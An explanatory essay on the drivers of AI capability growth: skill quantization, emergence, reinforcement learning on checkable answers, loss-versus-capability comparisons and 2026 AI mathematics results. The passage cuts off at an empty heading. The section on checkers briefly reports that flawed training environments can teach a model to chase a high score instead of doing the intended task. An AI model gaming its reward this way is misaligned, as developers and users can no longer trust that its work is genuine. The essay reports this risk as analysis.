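A language model learns a huge number of things during training, and its average loss usually falls smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that this smooth curve is the sum of many small jumps. In their model, knowledge consists of separate skills, which they call quanta. A network has either learned a skill or not, and it learns the most frequently useful skills first. If the *k*-th skill is useful in a share *p<sub>k</sub>* of cases, and these shares follow a power law, so does the loss that remains after learning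 *n* skills:

$$p_k\propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad L_n-L_\infty\propto n^{-\alpha}.$$

*L*<sub>∞</sub> is the loss that would remain if the network had learned every skill. The derivation assumes that each case needs only one skill and that every skill reduces the loss by the same amount where it is needed. For example, if α is 1, the second skill is useful a quarter as often as the first and the tenth a hundredth as often:

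| Skills learned | Avoidable loss remaining | Reduction in that loss from the next skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 0.60% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.1% |

The 1,001st skill reduces the remaining loss by only a thousandth, too little to notice on a plot. But in the rare cases that need this skill, the network goes from failure to success in one step.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on 500 parity problems mixed together, some much more common than others. Networks learned individual problems abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly along a power law. In a later experiment with 64 parity problems, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, found that the average loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on a typical single problem.

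The evidence from real text is weaker. Michaud and colleagues examined Pythia, a family of openly available language models with published checkpoints. Loss fell with model size as a power law with an exponent of about 0.083, so a model ten times larger had about 17% less loss. On some words the loss dropped at one particular size, but on most it improved at several sizes. The theory can explain this if most words require several skills, but it is hard to refute because any sharp improvement can be attributed to one skill and any gradual improvement to many. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they accept that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation.

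Frequency is also unlikely to be the only thing that determines the order. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that the model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps. Minniti and colleagues add the difficulty of a skill given what the network already knows:

$$\text{time to learn a skill}\propto\frac{\text{difficulty given current skills}}{\text{frequency of use}}.$$

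A skill that makes others easier could set off a series of improvements. For instance, calculating *x*<sup>8</sup> directly may be hard, but a network that has learned to square numbers can do it by squaring three times.

Some steps in learning arithmetic are hidden in the loss curve. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) trained a model to add three-digit numbers and grouped examples whose loss fell at the same times. The groups separated the digit positions but did not reveal carrying. They then split each change in loss by the direction in which the model's parameters moved, and found a group of examples that matched learning to carry. Several skills can lower the loss on one example, so even that example's own loss curve may not show when the model learned each skill.

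### The role of random seeds

Chance can also make gradual change look abrupt. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* trained networks of different sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds for each size, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The results fell into two clusters. At a certain network size, the most common result jumped from failure to success, although the share of runs that succeeded had been rising much more gradually.

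Someone who trains only one network of each size can easily mistake this for a threshold. Suppose the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Training one network of each size would then have a 57% chance of showing a clean threshold, with every network below it failing and every network above it succeeding. That threshold could fall between any two adjacent sizes.

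Networks also needed a minimum size to succeed. One-layer networks never managed the longer sums, however wide they were, and highly successful runs first appeared with three layers. But networks had to be well above this minimum before most runs succeeded. When a developer's model fails, it may therefore be too small, or the run may just have been unlucky.

The same study also tested two real language models, the 0.5-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Training each model from scratch many times would have cost too much, so the researchers reset its last layers to random values and retrained it on news text mixed with exam questions, repeating this 80 times. When exam questions made up 10% of the data, the smaller model's runs split into two groups, one with accuracy near zero and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The larger model's runs all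 reached about 25% or higher. The two groups differed mainly in whether the model had learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer, so the split shows little about knowledge or reasoning.

### Transitions in small language models

The best-studied transition in language models is learning to copy. If a name was followed by a particular word earlier in a text, a model can predict that word when the name appears again. It does this with attention heads, components that select which earlier parts of the text to use. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a 2022 study of 34 models in which every model with more than one layer learned to do this abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of text.

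*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten random seeds for each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All the models with 160 million or more parameters learned it, but some smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied between seeds. The probability of the right answer rose sharply between neighbouring checkpoints, which were usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000.

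To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump and inserted them into the checkpoint just before it. This recovered most of the improvement. The earlier model could already do most of what the task required, but had not learned which parts of the text to attend to.

A simpler kind of attention head, which looks at the previous word, forms first. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports that in Pythia models this precursor was already at about ten times its baseline after 1.07 billion tokens, when copying was still almost absent. By the next stage, the models could copy well. The same order held in two other families of models. The precursor is more useful than the measures for grokking because researchers already know what to look for. However, public checkpoints are often too far apart to show how much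 warning it gives. In one family, the precursor was present at 1 billion tokens and copying at 21 billion, with no measurement between them.

A model may show early internal signs only of difficult abilities. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) found an internal change about 49,000 training steps before a 2.8-billion-parameter model acquired a hard ability, but found none for seven easier benchmarks.

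Other abilities develop gradually. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), language models' internal representations of numbers improved smoothly from the start of training, as did separate networks trained on nine-digit addition. On three-digit addition, however, one network grokked and another with a different seed never learned to solve new sums. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) tested what information researchers could extract from a model's internal activity. Distinctions that depended on a single word appeared within 1,000 steps, while those that required combining several words emerged slowly. The paper suggests this as a general rule, but copying is an exception because it requires combining information from different places and still appears abruptly.

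The order in which models learn skills is more regular than the speed at which they learn them. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), Liu, Sun and colleagues tracked 91 simple tasks in nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models learned the tasks in similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean identical orders. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic was among the last. The models mostly learned tasks that combined two skills after they had learned the skills separately. The checkpoints were about 20 billion tokens apart, which is too far apart to show whether each skill appeared suddenly.

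The smallest experiments are the least informative about larger models. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained one model with 3.6 million parameters on a small collection of Shakespeare. Its output changed abruptly from word fragments to real words, but the change did not show in the loss curve.

### What applies to frontier models

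Power and colleagues' networks had about 400,000 parameters. GPT-3, from 2020, was more than 400,000 times larger. Even the 13-billion-parameter model in Liu and colleagues' study was less than a tenth of GPT-3's size. The tasks in all these experiments are also far simpler than writing a proof or a large program.

The finding most likely to carry over is that a smooth average can hide abrupt changes. This is partly arithmetic and holds for a network of any size that learns many skills at different times. A smooth loss curve therefore does not rule out that a particular skill will appear suddenly. Models of up to 13 billion parameters learn in a similar order, which is encouraging for forecasting, although nobody has shown that this extends to skills such as finding a new mathematical argument.

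The long delay in grokking is less likely to occur in language model pretraining. The networks that learned small arithmetic tables trained on the same few thousand examples thousands of times, whereas a language model trains mostly on new, varied text. A delay like the one in parity problems is more plausible in frontier models, because it requires only a task on which partial knowledge doesn't improve performance, not repeated data. Reinforcement learning with rare rewards can create similar conditions.

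The effect of random seeds on frontier models is hard to measure. But in the small-scale experiments, larger models learned a given skill more reliably, so luck probably matters most for skills at the limit of what a model can learn. These skills also attract attention when a new model is the first to have them.

Even if a frontier model learns a skill abruptly, the public sees a jump only when the previous release lacked that skill. Abrupt learning could explain why a new release can suddenly solve a particular kind of problem. It does not explain well why capability indices have grown faster since 2024. An index averages over many skills, so separate jumps should largely smooth out unless many tasks depended on the same missing skill. Learning to copy may have had such a broad effect, but small models learn to do it very early in training, and frontier models could do it long before 2024.

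## Training on checkable answers and spending more computation per problem

Capability indices have risen faster since 2024, which abrupt learning of single skills does not easily explain. The leading explanation is that developers changed what they do after pretraining. They began to train models at length on problems with checkable answers, and the resulting reasoning models use far more computation on each problem. Because the two changes arrived together, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

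### The training loop

In each round of reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model writes several attempts at each problem in a batch. It chooses each token partly at random, so the attempts differ. A program checks them and usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely and attempts like the failed ones less likely. The next round starts from the adjusted model.

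One common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt only with the other attempts at the same problem:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}.$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reward for attempt *i*, *r̄* is the group's average reward and *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. *A* sets how strongly the algorithm encourages or discourages that attempt. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, *A* is 1.7 for each correct attempt and −0.6 for each wrong one. If only one is correct, its *A* is 3.9, so a rare success has more influence than a common one.

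The best-known early demonstration came from the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying this kind of training to a pretrained model without first showing it worked solutions. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model's answers also grew much longer during training. Eighteen months later, several AI systems got full marks at the international olympiad, where contestants have to write proofs.

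### Where a threshold can arise

If every attempt at a problem fails, all the rewards are equal and the algorithm learns nothing from that problem. With 64 attempts, the formula for pass@*k* gives these chances of at least one success:

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of any reward in 64 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% |
| 1% | 47% |
| 5% | 96% |

Raising a model's success rate on a problem from 0.1% to 5% would barely show on a benchmark, but the model would go from hardly ever learning from that problem to almost always learning from it. Problems also stop being useful when they become too easy, because the algorithm has nothing to compare when all 64 attempts in a group succeed. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) concludes that rewards for final answers become useful when training stays near the limit of what the model can already do.

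Success also makes further success easier to learn. In a simple model, training changes only the log-odds of solving one type of problem, and raises them in proportion to their effect on the success rate *p*. The success rate then grows as

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=p^2(1-p)^2 .$$

Dividing rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, makes the early stage faster. The last column shows the effect for very large groups of attempts:

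| Rise in success rate | Share of training time | Share with GRPO's division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 88% | 63% |
| 1% to 10% | 9% | 21% |
| 10% to 90% | 3% | 16% |

The success rate would look flat for a long time and then rise rapidly, even though the log-odds were increasing throughout.

This may help explain why the method became so useful when it did. In 2021 the best score on the MATH benchmark was 6.9%, so models of that time would have earned few rewards on competition problems. Better pretraining could have made later models accurate enough for an existing method to work. But developers could have started with easier problems, so the threshold alone does not determine the timing.

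### A sudden gain in a controlled experiment

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, produced a jump of this kind in a small language model, a four-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the factories and generated new puzzles, so the model could not have seen solutions in pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the factory had to accept only robots whose tape contained a given colour pattern. The original model solved none of the 100 test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

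Rewarding the model only for factories that passed every test did not improve it. When Sun and colleagues instead rewarded the share of tests passed, the model improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than 0.01% of its factories fully correct. After this warm-up, they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

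The jump depended heavily on the preparation. In another version, practising first on a family of puzzles that also involved matching patterns led to success, but practising on a similarly difficult family that treated the colours as binary digits did not. Reusing earlier successful attempts made the jump happen earlier but slowed the improvement after it. On a harder family, the model never produced a correct factory, even with partial credit.

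Frontier developers train much larger models on many kinds of problem at once. Jumps like this one on separate kinds of problem would mostly disappear in an average, as with abrupt learning in pretraining, so the experiment does little to explain why capability indices have grown faster.

### Large gains with almost no change in pretraining loss

Comparing models whose pretraining was about equally good is a better test of the leading explanation. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this possible by publishing the company's pretraining losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan was responding to OpenAI, which had published its own losses two weeks earlier. This table uses figures from a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The scores are on AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index.

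| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Only the shapes of the Claude and OpenAI loss curves can be compared, not the loss values, because each company measures loss on its own code (oaoage, *Anthropic の研究*, 2026).

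OpenAI improved on GPT-4o in two ways. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss and scored 10 points higher on the index. The reasoning models o1 and o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 15.5 and 22 points higher. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025, and at that pace a 22-point gain would take roughly a year and a half. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound.

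The same thing happened among Anthropic's models in 2026. An unreleased model from August had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8, while Claude Fable 5.2 had a loss of 0.237 and scored 179.4. Claude Opus 5.5 had a worse loss than the August model, 0.243, but scored higher, at 177.4.

These comparisons strongly suggest that most of OpenAI's gain from GPT-4o to o3 came after pretraining. They do not show how much came from reinforcement learning on checkable answers, because developers also use worked examples and human judgements after pretraining, and the reasoning models' scores also benefit from working longer on each problem. Equal loss on code also doesn't guarantee equally good pretraining in mathematics, since a developer could add mathematical text that barely changes how well the model predicts code.

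OpenAI's curve shows the same pattern over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in pretraining loss. He infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely after pretraining, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. But OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens with GPT-4o. If the new tokens were 10% longer, a model that predicted text equally well would have about 10% higher loss per token. The similar losses of GPT-4 (0.91) and GPT-4o (0.904) could therefore hide a real improvement. The change doesn't affect the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3.

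### The faster fall in loss in 2026

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the OpenAI loss curve and argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining and that later methods mostly harness it. According to Cotra and Denain, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. 机器之心 reports losses of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November.

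These small differences in loss add up over a long text. A loss of 0.904 corresponds to an average probability of 40% for the correct token, and a loss of 0.761 to 47%. Over a 100-token passage, the model with the lower loss would give the correct text a probability about 1.6 million times higher.

In 2024 the capability index began to rise faster while the loss barely moved. In 2026 the loss began to fall about seven times faster, but OpenAI's scores on the index have not sped up similarly. A given fall in loss therefore does not produce a predictable gain in capability.

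Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's researchers suspect models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that uses them poorly could score lower than expected despite an excellent loss. METR proposed this explanation on 5 December as a hypothesis, in a research note that received less review than its usual reports.

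Another possibility is that the sudden fall in loss was partly a delayed gain. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, an average of roughly 0.06 a year over four years. That is much less than 0.156 but still more than twice the earlier rate. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim that it is definitely right.

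The researcher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz reports this concern and doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little text for the test.

Lower loss may still matter a lot for the hardest problems. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) summarises OpenAI's account that groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at a loss of about 0.76. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. The model at 0.76 had presumably also been trained further after pretraining, so its results do not show which stage was responsible. No one predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, as Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked when OpenAI published the curve.

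Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster recently. It fell by about 0.016 a year between June 2024 (0.279) and April 2026 (0.250, for Mythos Preview), then by about 0.043 a year until November (0.225, for an internal model). Better pretraining may therefore have contributed to Anthropic's recent acceleration. This weakens nostalgebraist's suggestion that the acceleration was simply the delayed effect of large-scale reasoning training, although that training could still be the larger cause.

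### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives models new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argued that it makes existing abilities more reliable. The trained models did better than the original ones with a single attempt, but the original models caught up or overtook them with many attempts. The paper concluded that the training methods of the time did not produce fundamentally new patterns of reasoning, possibly because models explored too few new approaches.

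Training can raise a model's score when it gets one attempt per problem but lower its score when it gets many attempts and only one has to be correct. Suppose the original model solves half the problems in a benchmark on 20% of attempts and the other half on 1%. Training raises its success rate to 90% on the first half but lowers it to zero on the second, because the model stops producing unusual approaches.

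| Attempts allowed | 1 | 10 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.5% | 49% | 74% | 96% |
| Trained model | 45% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Luck can explain part of such a crossover. Someone guessing random whole numbers from 0 to 999 would have a 23% chance of hitting the right AIME answer within 256 attempts. Luck is a much less likely explanation when the answer is a program or a proof.

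*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* also cites evidence that some models improved noticeably after training on a single example, or even with spurious rewards. Such training can hardly have taught the models much new mathematics, so it probably brought out abilities they already had.

Supporters of the other view replied that longer or better-designed training can go further. Sun and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 experiment in which a model given prolonged training solved puzzles that had been very hard for the original model. Their own factory puzzles are a stronger example, since training raised the success rate from zero in 128 attempts to nearly 100%. But a model with a true success rate of about 0.02% could still have no successes in 12,800 attempts. At that rate, the original model would have an 86% chance of solving a typical puzzle within 10,000 attempts.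 Partial credit also gave the model information that rewarding only complete answers would not have.

In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues trained the same model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training, it solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined skills it had practised separately, compared with almost none before. It still solved almost none of the problems that required a qualitatively different approach, such as finding starting conditions that make the motion repeat exactly.

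The disagreement continued in two papers from 2026. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that training with a curriculum, a planned sequence of tasks, can take a model beyond its original abilities. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* warns of the opposite effect, in which success after many attempts falls as success on the first attempt rises.

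Part of the disagreement comes from the length of the problems. Suppose training raises the chance of getting each step right from 50% to 95%, and a solution counts only if all its steps are right:

| Steps needed | Before training, 1 attempt | Before training, 256 attempts | After training, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | Almost 100% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 22% | 60% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 36% |

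Training seems to make the model more reliable at five-step problems, which it could already sometimes solve. It also seems to give the model a new ability to solve 20-step problems, although the model has not learned any new kind of step. It is unclear how often training can teach a model a kind of step it would otherwise never take.

### Gains from computation at answer time

A model can score higher without further training if it uses more computation to answer each problem. OpenAI's September 2024 announcement of o1 showed that the model's AIME score rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computation used per problem, so each equal gain required several times as much computation as the last.

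Repeated attempts can produce a line like this when problems vary widely in difficulty. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of problems on which each attempt succeeds 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001% of the time, and a perfect checker picks out any correct answer:

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 2% | 15% | 35% | 55% | 75% |

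From 10 attempts upwards, every tenfold increase in attempts adds about 20 points, because it brings another fifth of the problems within reach.

A better model can raise a score as much as extra attempts can. If another model were ten times as likely to solve each of these problems in a single attempt, it would solve about 35% of them with 10 attempts, the same as the first model with 100. Readers cannot tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or more computation unless the tester reports how much computation each model used. This applies to o1's results in programming contests, which depended heavily on the number of submissions, and probably to part of the gap between o3's two FrontierMath scores.

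### Why repeated attempts need a reliable checker

When no checker is available, a common method is to have the model attempt the problem many times and choose its most frequent answer. This raised the AIME score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero from 71.0% to 86.7%. The method fails when a wrong answer is more common than the correct one. If a model gives the correct answer 20% of the time and the same wrong answer 35% of the time, more attempts make the method more likely to choose the wrong answer.

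A checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers causes a similar problem. Suppose it always accepts correct answers and accepts a fraction *f* of wrong ones. Of the answers it accepts, the fraction that is correct is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

| Success rate per attempt | Checker accepts 1% of wrong answers | Checker accepts 0.01% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% correct | 99.9% correct |
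| 1% | 50% correct | 99% correct |
| 0.1% | 9% correct | 91% correct |
| 0.01% | 1% correct | 50% correct |

More attempts do not improve these percentages, because they produce more wrong answers that pass as well as more correct ones. Finding solutions to very hard problems requires a checker whose error rate is well below the model's success rate, which is why Lean is so valuable for large searches. Software tests may be good enough for ordinary bugs but much too weak to identify a correct solution that appears once in ten thousand attempts.

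Errors in the checker do more damage in training, because the algorithm makes the model produce more of whatever passes. 机器之心 writes that Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and that Kaplan warns about flaws in even one of them. If an environment is flawed, heavy optimisation can teach the model to seek a high score instead of doing the intended task.

### Separating training from answer-time computation

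Comparing scores at different amounts of computation gives a rough idea of how much the training and the extra computation each contribute. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 AIME problems on average. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83%, and using a trained scoring model to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%.

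The last 19 points came from additional attempts and better selection, with o1's parameters unchanged. But the first 62 points combine the effects of training and longer working, since o1 writes much more than GPT-4o before it answers. Limiting o1's working to GPT-4o's length would not fully separate these effects, because o1 learned to use long working partly through that training. A fairer test would run both models at several computation budgets and compare their scores across all of them.

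Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first model with an option for long reasoning, scored 7.6 points higher than 3.6. Version 3.6, which lacked that option, had scored 2.9 points higher than 3.5. Long reasoning may explain the larger gain, but training may well have improved at the same time.

According to a comment on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, reinforcement learning may have started to help before models wrote long reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unusually good at programming for its time, which made people suspect that Anthropic had used reinforcement learning, and the commenter says Claude 3.5 and 3.6 kept up well with o1 on programming tasks. This would fit Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which dates the break to April 2024, about five months before OpenAI announced o1. But the explanation is a guess about undisclosed training, and with so few models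 the estimated date could easily be several months off.

The causes also differ in how long they can last. A single tenfold increase in computation per problem produces a level shift, while a lasting slope change requires computation per problem to keep multiplying or models to keep getting better at using it. Training has a similar limit, according to a comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*. Developers could increase the computation for reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of the total. If it began at 1% of the amount used for pretraining and grew tenfold every six months, it would match pretraining in a year, and after that it could grow only as fast as total computation. The comment estimates that this would put time horizons less than a year ahead of their old trend.

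METR's horizons have not shown that slowdown so far, since they kept doubling about every four months through 2026. Reinforcement learning may have had more room to improve than the comment assumed. Its gains may also have slowed just as gains from better pretraining began to replace them, which would explain why OpenAI's falling loss did not produce a matching acceleration in the index. Nobody outside the company has the data to test this.

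### Better methods and more computation

Training on checkable answers is an example of algorithmic progress, which means improving methods to get more capability from the same amount of computation. Kaplan argues that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capability in recent years. His strongest evidence is that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable at the time, with less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations each. Outsiders had generally assumed much more. He thinks a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a single training run.

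backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, so the company has not simply moved the computation to a later stage. A reply there points out that "most" models leaves room for exceptions, and that the Mythos and Fable models may have used more. If so, the evidence is weakest for exactly the models with the highest scores. Anthropic has also not published the amount for each model, which readers would need to calculate how much its methods improved.

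*My picture of the present in AI* gives a less precise estimate, a personal judgement that perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress comes from algorithms. Any such percentage assumes that the contributions of methods and computation can be separated. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains why they often cannot be. In an example with invented numbers, a design called mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10<sup>20</sup> operations but 4 times as efficient in a run of 10<sup>25</sup>. A developer who scales up by that much gets most of the method's benefit only because of the extra computation.

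Researchers also need computation to find better methods, even if no single training run becomes larger. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula like Cotra's, but with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for the computation spent on experiments. Tripling both inputs triples progress in methods, but tripling labour alone raises it only 1.8-fold. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computation for their experiments. On that assumption, he estimates that AI assistance caused less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, whereas METR estimates 80%. Kaplan likewise calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

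The cause of the fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 is also uncertain. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the losses plotted against training computation instead of dates. If models trained with equal computation had very different losses, better methods or data would be responsible. If all the losses lay on one curve, the rapid fall would be mostly due to larger training runs.

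## The open problems solved in 2026 as a test case

AI systems settled many well-known open problems in 2026. We can use these results to test the proposed causes without relying on any capability scale. The main weakness of this evidence is that companies chose which problems to try and when to publish.

### January to September

The first results were modest. Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom has catalogued since 2023. In January, several were changed from open to solved and credited to AI systems, according to Storyboard18. Mathematicians who assessed the solutions found that some models had made progress on their own, while others had mainly helped to find earlier work. Later, Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro settled an Erdős problem that is also on Green's list. It concerns how many whole numbers can remain if, for each of many primes, one rules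 out half of the possible remainders.

OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May made a much greater impression. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes mathematicians including Jacob Tsimerman, who had once tried to disprove the conjecture himself. The proof was 18 pages long, short enough for specialists to read. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a later Lean version needed 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument relies on a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked.

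By August 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude Fable had refuted the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. Under the conjecture, if a map defined by polynomials stretches volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial map must undo it. A computer can check a counterexample by multiplying out the stretching factor to confirm that it is a nonzero constant, and by confirming that two different points land in the same place.

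At the start of August, OpenAI published ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The main question in each had seen no progress for at least a decade. One result constructs a group that is not "sofic", which roughly means that permutations of finite sets cannot closely approximate it. An internal version of Astra found the arguments, people wrote them up with its help, and the model then produced Lean proofs.

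Later that month, in a paper written using Claude, Alpöge announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which means coordinates made of complex numbers can cover it consistently. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid, quoted in Quanta Magazine, complained that the nearly 100-page paper was very poorly written. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had also just found a singularity in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction.

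The Navier–Stokes equations add friction, and the prize problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution in which the flow breaks down. The solution includes an external force on the fluid, which the Clay Institute's official statement of the problem allows. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists this result among the theorems with formal proofs.

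The model's exact role is disputed. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had been working on the same problem, accused OpenAI of accessing their data, using their ideas and then spending about $15 million on computation. OpenAI denies this.

### October to December, apart from the Riemann hypothesis

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, along with some Lean proofs. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits an internal frontier model with the results. Almost every result came from one agent given one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

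Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, break down the claims. OpenAI says the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. The model had tried about 4,000 problems:

| Outcome | Problems | Share of the 4,000 tried |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | About 234 | 5.9% |
| Special cases solved | About 100 | 2.5% |
| Other progress | About 38 | 1.0% |
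| Total | 372 | 9.3% |

Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

Later in October, AI systems at two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for *n* variables to satisfy a list of conditions that each mention three of them. Under the hypothesis, solving 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with *n* in the worst case. An algorithm that needed about 2<sup>√*n*</sup> steps would refute this but still be too slow to settle whether P equals NP.

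Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) describes OpenAI's refutation, released on 26 October with a Lean proof, and the simpler proofs that researchers posted within days. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) reports that the company's own model discovered the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. A rotation in three dimensions maps its axis to itself, and the problem is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space likewise maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. Claude's counterexample shows that some do not. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026), Anthropic's researchers confirmed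 the argument and a formal version passed proof checkers.

The last results of the period are the hardest for outsiders to assess. Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement* on cryptography of 5 December that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was new and valid. According to *1st August 2026* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic had already announced cryptographic weaknesses in late July, discovered with Claude Mythos Preview at a cost of $100,000 in tokens.

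### The Riemann hypothesis from August to November

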